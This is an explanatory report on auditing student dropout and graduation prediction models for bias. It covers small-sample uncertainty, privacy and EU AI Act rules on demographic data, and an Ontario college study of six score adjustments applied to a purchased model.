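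*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) proposes a randomisation test because ABROCA does not follow any standard distribution. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the students, recalculates ABROCA, and repeats this many times. If few of the shuffled values are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper also simulates samples and groups of different sizes to estimate the test's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a bias that exists.

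An audit can establish little about a group as small as the 44 Indigenous students at the university studied in *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*. Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker used first-year records to predict which of 14,706 students would graduate within six years. They trained five models on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest, which left only about ten American Indian students in the test data. Because the university planned to offer extra advice to students at risk, the researchers worried most about at-risk students the models would fail to identify.

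The models missed American Indian students 10 to 12 percentage points more often than other students, but none of these gaps was statistically significant. They may be real, or they may come from one or two students. The models missed White students only 3 to 4 points more often than others, but this gap was significant in all five models. The test data included more than a thousand White students, enough to detect a small difference. A reader who looked only for significant results would conclude that the models were biased against White students and fair to American Indian students, even though the gap for American Indian students was larger.

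Anderson and colleagues also checked whether a separate model for each group would predict better, and found no meaningful gain for any group. For the large groups, this is good evidence against aggregation bias. For American Indian students, the AUCs of separate models ranged from 0.46 to 0.86, depending on the model type. The general models scored about 0.66 for these students, with a standard error of 0.18, so their true performance could be anywhere from far worse than chance to perfect. The researchers caution against drawing conclusions about the smallest groups.

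A simple calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose that 10 students in a small group drop out and the model catches 7 of them. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* students is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 10, the margin is 28 percentage points, so the model's true detection rate could be from 42% to 98%. This formula is rough for such small numbers, and an exact method gives 35% to 93%. If the model catches 85% of the dropouts in the majority group, the auditor cannot tell whether it detects dropouts in the small group much less well or slightly better.

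An auditor would need records of about 320 dropouts to reduce the margin of error to 5 points. At the university Anderson and colleagues studied, 32 American Indian students from seven years of admissions failed to graduate, so an auditor there would have to wait about 70 years, even if the developers used none of those students to train the model. The only practical way to get enough records is to pool them from many universities that use the same model. Until then, the auditor should report the result for the group as "unknown" and give the range of possible values.

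### Privacy and the data an audit needs

Many researchers never make these comparisons. *Who's Learning?*, a survey of five years of papers in educational data mining, found that most reported at least one fact about students' demographics, but only 15% used such facts in their analyses. Some developers cannot compare groups because they do not have the demographic data.

Ryan Baker, a co-author of several of the studies above, argues that privacy rules can prevent people from detecting bias. A company that is not allowed to learn its users' race cannot calculate error rates by race, even if proxies for race bias its model. Rules that require early deletion of data have a similar effect. Researchers can check a prediction about a thirteen-year-old's chances of finishing high school only about five years later, and only if somebody has kept the prediction and can match it to the student.

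One argument for collecting less data is that organisations find other uses for what they hold. Wisconsin and several universities had their students' race on file and made it an input to their risk scores. Stolen records can also expose a student's disability or ethnicity, however good the audit was. Students in small groups are most at risk. The university in Anderson and colleagues' study had 22 Pacific Islander students, so publishing detailed results for them could reveal who had failed. Wisconsin removed figures for groups of fewer than 20 before releasing its studies, which protected those students but also hid any bias against them.

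Some auditors guess the missing information. Gardner and colleagues had no record of learners' gender, so they used software to infer it from first names and excluded learners with ambiguous names. Guessing avoids asking students anything, but it tends to make bias look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the software puts a random 10% of each in the wrong one, a true gap of 10 points will appear as 8. Guessing also does little for privacy, because it assigns people a sensitive characteristic without their knowledge.

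Baker's argument is stronger for software that affects a student's grades, admission or funding, where undetected bias can do lasting harm, than for a low-stakes practice app with a few hundred users. The app's developers would learn almost nothing from an audit by race. When an audit is worthwhile, the school is often best placed to do it, because it already has the scores, outcomes and demographic records and does not need to send students' ethnicity to the company.

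### Legal duties

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 still forbids American schools and colleges that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin, but it does not itself require them to audit software. The European Union's AI Act is more specific and classifies AI as high-risk if it is used to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, determine the level of education a person can receive, or monitor tests for cheating. Essay-marking software clearly falls into this category, but a dropout score that counsellors use only to decide whom to talk to is harder to classify.

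Companies that develop high-risk systems must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent and correct these biases. The duty to look for bias matters more, because representative data can still have biased labels.

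The AI Act includes a narrow exception meant to settle the privacy dispute. European law normally restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or family income. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, lets developers use these data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. Developers must restrict and document access, not share the data with other parties, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

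The amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, such as schools, and to developers and users of other AI. It does not require them to check for bias, so a school that suspects bias can decide not to investigate. The conditions also make small groups harder to study. Read literally, the ban on sharing would stop universities from using this exception to pool students' ethnic records, and the deletion rule limits how many years of records an auditor can combine.

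The permission already applies, so that developers can prepare, but the duties for high-risk education systems start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management for AI providers, and are still working on the rest. Companies that follow such standards are presumed to comply with the law, so the unfinished ones could influence which gaps developers measure and how many students they test.

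## Correcting a purchased model: a test at an Ontario college

An audit can show a college that its early warning system serves one group of students worse than another, but the college often has no way to change the model. Some colleges subscribe to a finished product, such as EAB's Navigate, and others buy a platform that builds a model automatically from their own student records. In both cases the company usually keeps the model's workings secret, so the college cannot make the corrections that Gándara and colleagues tried before and during training, and can only adjust the model's scores.

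*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such adjustments on records from a public college in Ontario, Canada. The title refers to an adjustment that makes the figures on a dashboard look fairer while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse.

McConvey and Guha (2024), in *This is not a data problem*, had earlier interviewed 33 people at the same site. They name it as Centennial College, where McConvey worked. Public money had fallen from 54% to 32% of Ontario colleges' funding in a decade, and managers wanted to use predictions to decide where to put scarce staff. The college had bought a model-building platform, but its data scientists could see little of the platform's automated steps and could not adjust the algorithms it chose. They could improve a model only by adding inputs.

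### The stand-in model and its errors

The researchers could not experiment on the college's working system, so they built a stand-in of the same general type, which combines many decision trees. They had 168,550 records of students entering their first semester, 97,599 domestic and 70,951 international. The 46 inputs were all known at enrolment and included high-school grades, English scores, age, gender and part of the postcode. The researchers used half of the records to train two models, one for domestic and one for international students, a quarter to calibrate the scores and set up the adjustments, and the last 42,138 for testing. The stand-in had an AUC of 0.86. From then on, the researchers treated it as closed, so they could not inspect its internal workings or retrain it when making adjustments.

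The paper counts "predicted to succeed" as the positive result, the reverse of the usual practice with early warning systems. Its "false positives" are therefore students who got no flag and did not finish, and its "false negatives" are students who were flagged but finished.

Before calibration, the model predicted success for 85.6% of international students and 70.4% of domestic students. Calibration raised these figures to 91.6% and 75.6%, which widened the gap slightly, from 15.2 to 16 percentage points.

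That gap does not establish bias. The paper's error rates imply that about 84% of the international students in the test and about 66% of the domestic students finished on time, so the real gap was slightly larger than the predicted one. The rates also imply that about four in five flags were correct in both groups. When flags are equally reliable but base rates differ, the errors must fall unequally, as they did here. The calibrated model missed 56% of the international students who did not finish on time, compared with 44% of the domestic ones. It wrongly flagged 8% of the domestic students who finished on time, compared with 2% of the international ones.

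As in Wisconsin, which group fared worse depends on what a flag does. Domestic students fared worse if a flag mostly marks a student as weak, while international students fared worse if it brings help. The choice of measure matters elsewhere too. *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success* (2020) found gender and racial bias in a university's model on two of three fairness measures.

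### Six adjustments

All six adjustments work on finished scores, one characteristic at a time:

- A single threshold (GetFair) searches for the one cut-off, applied to everybody, that best combines accuracy with similar flag rates.
- Separate recalibration (decoupled classifiers) refits the link between score and outcome for each group.
- Borderline relabelling (reject option) changes only the uncertain predictions, in favour of the group it takes to be disadvantaged.
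- Bias scores (MBS) flip predictions that lie close to the threshold and look typical of one group.
- Counterfactual correction (bias mitigation) estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces the ones that seem most affected.
- Separate thresholds (group-balanced conformal prediction) give each group its own cut-off, so that the same share of each is flagged.

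The table gives the results for domestic (D) and international (I) students, in percentages. Missed students are counted as a share of those who did not finish, and false alarms as a share of those who did.

| Adjustment | Flagged, D | Flagged, I | Missed, D | Missed, I | False alarms, D | False alarms, I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (calibrated model) | 24 | 8 | 44 | 56 | 8 | 2 |
| Single threshold | 21 | 8 | 50 | 56 | 5 | 2 |
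| Separate recalibration | 24 | 8 | 44 | 56 | 8 | 2 |
| Borderline relabelling | 29 | 8 | 38 | 58 | 12 | 2 |
| The same, other group favoured | 21 | 12 | 50 | 46 | 5 | 4 |
| Bias scores | 24 | 9 | 44 | 55 | 8 | 2 |
| Counterfactual correction | 24 | 4 | 44 | 77 | 8 | 1 |
| Separate thresholds | 53 | 56 | 16 | 9 | 37 | 50 |

Recalibrating the two groups separately changed nothing because the researchers had already calibrated them that way. Applying the single threshold removed some domestic students from the list but had almost no effect on international students.

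### Relabelling borderline cases

The relabelling rule applies to students whose predicted chance of success is between 40% and 60%. Everyone in that band who belongs to the disadvantaged group becomes "predicted to succeed", and everyone else in it gets a flag. The rule favours people whose chances the model may underestimate. This makes sense for a job or a loan, where the favourable prediction brings the benefit.

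The researchers' version treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. When it compared domestic and international students, that group was the international students, who already had the higher predictions. Their predicted success rate rose slightly, to 92.1%, while the domestic rate fell to 71.3%, so the gap grew from 16 points to almost 21. The model wrongly flagged more of the domestic students who would finish, but missed fewer of those who would not.

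McConvey and colleagues then ran the method again, this time favouring the group with the lower predicted success rate. The gap shrank to less than 9 points. They stress that the model now missed half of the domestic students who did not finish. But both error rates were also nearly equal across the two groups, with 50% and 46% missed and 5% and 4% falsely flagged. By the paper's rates, this version missed roughly 230 more students in all, out of about 11,100 who did not finish, and raised about 70 fewer false alarms. That is a small loss, and a better result than the paper suggests when it concludes that no method delivered consistent gains. The college would have had to know which group to favour, and the researchers point out that a low predicted success rate is not enough to determine that either.

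### Flipping predictions judged biased

Counterfactual correction normally puts a question to the model: what would it predict for this student if only the student's group were different? A closed model cannot be queried in this way, so the researchers trained a simple substitute on the college's own inputs and outcomes. For each student they calculated

bias = *P*(success, real group) − *P*(success, other group)

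and marked the highest fifth. Within the smallest group, a second model then picked out the students most likely to be affected, and the substitute's prediction for the "other group" replaced the original one.

This was the other method that widened the gap, and it did more harm. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students who were missed from 56% to 77%. The paper's rates imply that about 580 of those 706 students, or around four in five, did not finish. The proportion was the same among all flagged international students, so the method did about as well as removing flags at random.

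The formula suggests something was wrong. A high value marks a student whose group raises the prediction, so a correction should lower it. The predictions rose instead, presumably because the substitute gave these students higher predictions than the stand-in did. Rerunning the method from 20 random starting points gave the same result for international students every time. When the researchers named domestic students as the disadvantaged group, the method changed no predictions.

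Bias scores did little to the gap between domestic and international students but a great deal to predictions by gender. If *p* is the predicted chance of success, the bias score is

*s* = ± [*P*(A) − *P*(B)] / (2|*p* − ½|)

with a plus sign for students predicted to succeed and a minus sign for flagged ones. *P*(A) and *P*(B) are the probabilities that the student belongs to group A or group B, and the small denominator makes *s* large near the threshold. The method flips every prediction whose *s* exceeds a cut-off. Because the researchers estimated the student's group from *p* alone, two students with the same score always got the same treatment, and the effect was much like moving one threshold for everybody.

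The researchers looked for a cut-off that would bring the groups' false-alarm rates within 5 points of each other. The method did this by removing nearly all the false alarms, which would look like a success if only false alarms were tracked, but it also removed thousands of correct flags. Among students who did not finish, the share not flagged rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. By the paper's rates, about 3,400 struggling students lost their flags, while some 1,450 others were spared a false alarm.

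Women and men were less than 4 points apart to begin with, so they already met the requirement. The most likely reason the method made such a large correction is a third category, students of unrecorded gender, where one in three graduates got a false alarm. If so, a few dozen records determined how the method treated thousands of other students.

### Separate thresholds for each group

To equalise flag rates, the researchers set each group's threshold so that about half its students would be predicted to succeed. The model then flagged 53% of domestic and 56% of international students. Before the adjustment, it had flagged between 8% and 25% of most groups, which the researchers consider about as many as advisers can handle. In their example of a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, the equalised thresholds would give each adviser 100 students to contact in the first weeks of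 term. The calibrated model's overall flag rate of about 18% would give each adviser about 35.

The list was long enough to miss few students, but it included half of the international students who went on to finish. About a quarter of the flags on international students were correct, compared with just over half of those on domestic students.

The size of the list follows from the 50% target, which the researchers chose. A college could use separate thresholds to flag 18% of each group and stay within its resources. Equal flag rates would still be a poor aim, because about 34% of domestic students do not finish, and flagging 18% would miss nearly half of those students even with perfect predictions. A college could instead set the thresholds to find the same share of struggling students in each group.

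### What adjusted scores cannot repair

Every adjustment leaves the labels unchanged. The college counts students as successful if they complete their programme within the time allowed, and as unsuccessful if they fail, withdraw or transfer. Students who move to a university, run out of money or cannot do the coursework all get the same label. An adjustment can change who is on the adviser's list, but the adviser still cannot tell from the score whether a student needs a bursary, a tutor or nothing.

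The merged label can also distort the comparison between groups. Suppose that 34 of every 100 domestic students do not finish, 12 of them because they transfer, while 16 of every 100 international students do not finish, one of them because of a transfer. The gap is 18 points with the merged label, but only 7 points (22 against 15) without the transfers. A method that seeks to find equal shares of "unsuccessful" students would send advisers to domestic students who are leaving for something better, and it would still pass its own fairness test.

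Past support also makes the label harder to interpret. The college had run support programmes for years but had no record of who took part, so nobody can tell which students finished only because of that help.

None of the methods worked well for the 154 students of unrecorded gender either. This category combines non-binary students, students who chose "other" or preferred not to say, and records with the gender missing, so its members may have nothing in common except how the college stored their data. The test set included 42 of them, of whom 18 finished. The calibrated model falsely flagged 6 of the 18 (33%), compared with 3% of women and 7% of men, though with so few students the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 57%. Separate recalibration did not change these students' results. Borderline relabelling removed one false alarm but missed three more students who did not finish.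 Bias scores removed all six false alarms but increased the number of missed students from 7 to 16 of the 24 who did not finish.

### Why such methods have worked elsewhere

The Ontario results come from one college, mostly from before Canada capped student visas in 2024, and from a stand-in model whose predictions nobody could compare with the real system's. The error rates are therefore only a rough guide to what a purchased model would do. The researchers looked at age, gender and residency separately, so they could not see how combined groups, such as older international women, fared. They had no data on race or disability, and the college had recorded for only 47% of students whether they were the first in their family to attend college.

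They also had to adapt the methods. Separate recalibration originally involved training a separate model for each group, and the method behind the separate thresholds was designed to equalize how reliable predictions were, not how often students were flagged. They dropped a seventh method because it handles only two groups and would have needed months of computing for a single comparison. The study is good evidence of what can happen when a college adapts published methods to a closed model, but weaker evidence against the methods themselves.

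The best results elsewhere come from El Salvador, where the education ministry could afford to help only some of the students likely to drop out. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) built a model to choose 10,000 of about 300,000 students in the state of San Salvador. The share of dropouts it identified differed greatly between students who were unusually old for their grade and everyone else.

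To correct this, they ranked each group by risk and worked out how many students from the top of each ranking they needed to include to find a given share of that group's dropouts. If the first 4,000 over-age students and the first 6,000 others each include 40% of their group's dropouts, those 10,000 students make up the list. They set the two numbers using one year's students and tested them on a later year's. The shares of dropouts found in each group became much more equal, and the proportion of correct flags changed by no more than 1 percentage point. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) compared several kinds of correction on this problem and three others, two of them outside education. Only the methods with separate thresholds for each group consistently removed the gaps.

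This correction needs only students' scores, groups and past outcomes, all of which the Ontario college had, but it may reduce accuracy more there than in El Salvador. The Salvadoran list covered about 3% of students. When the cut-off is that near the top of a ranking, the students just above and just below it are almost equally likely to drop out, so swapping some for others reduces accuracy little. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where the list is longer or the model predicts one group much less well.

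Borderline relabelling has also worked better when aimed at the right group. In *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, Jeong, Wu and colleagues predicted which of some 20,000 American students would be in the top half in ninth-grade maths. Among those who reached the top half, the model had underestimated 37% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students and 21% of White and Asian students. Relabelling could nearly close the gaps in error rates with competitive accuracy. A method designed to equalise error rates came closest to closing them but lost considerable accuracy. Both methods required each student's race at prediction time, and the methods that used race only in training could not close the gaps completely.

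A smaller study suggests that an adjustment can make false alarms more equal across groups without harming calibration. In *Predicting Early Dropout*, Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues (2021) compared the average risk a model assigned to engineering students who stayed. After the adjustment, this average was nearly the same for most pairs of groups. But the test covered only 258 students, including about 30 foreign students and 24 women if the course's usual proportions held.

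The effect of an adjustment also seems to depend on the size of the original gap. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied separate thresholds to data from eight settings, including lending, health care and the maths results of 395 students. The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases where groups' rates of favourable predictions had differed by more than 20 points, but widened it in 3 of 4 cases where the difference had been below 5. The Ontario college's 16-point gap lies between these ranges, so a college with a similar gap should test an adjustment on its own past students before using it.

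### Contracts, audit rights and in-house models

McConvey and colleagues would rather give colleges more control over the model than better ways to adjust its scores. They propose contracts that require the company to disclose whose records trained the model and why it uses each input. Contracts should also provide for regular audits, remedies when gaps exceed an agreed limit, and a right to have the model retrained when the student body changes. But one college has little bargaining power in a market with few sellers, and colleges get some software through cheap subscriptions that nobody reviews. Colleges might do better if they bought together.

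Audit rights can be of little use, because a company may cooperate as slowly as the contract allows and a college without specialists may not understand what it receives. A more modest right to dated copies of every score, and to notice before the company changes the model, would be easier to use. The college could use the scores to compare errors by group itself. It needs notice because thresholds chosen for one version of a model may be wrong for the next, and Narla observes that companies retrain on their own schedules.

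Some decisions do not depend on the company. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes a hypothetical university whose advisers must contact every student with a risk score of 60 or more within 48 hours. It lists what the university should settle first, including who approved the score, who may change the threshold and who answers for students it misclassifies. In Ontario, someone with that responsibility might have asked why the software treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one.

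Building a model in-house gives a college the most control but also demands the most from its staff. The stand-in model, built from a college's own records with widely available methods, was reasonably accurate, but it took a university research team to build it. Colleges with few resources struggle to keep people with those skills, and a model will go out of date if nobody maintains it.

The label may be easier to change than the model. It was the college's own administrative definition, so a college that feeds its records into a model-building platform may be able to supply a better one, such as one that doesn't count transfers as failures. To distinguish students who leave for lack of money from those who fail academically, the college would first have to ask students why they are leaving and record their answers.
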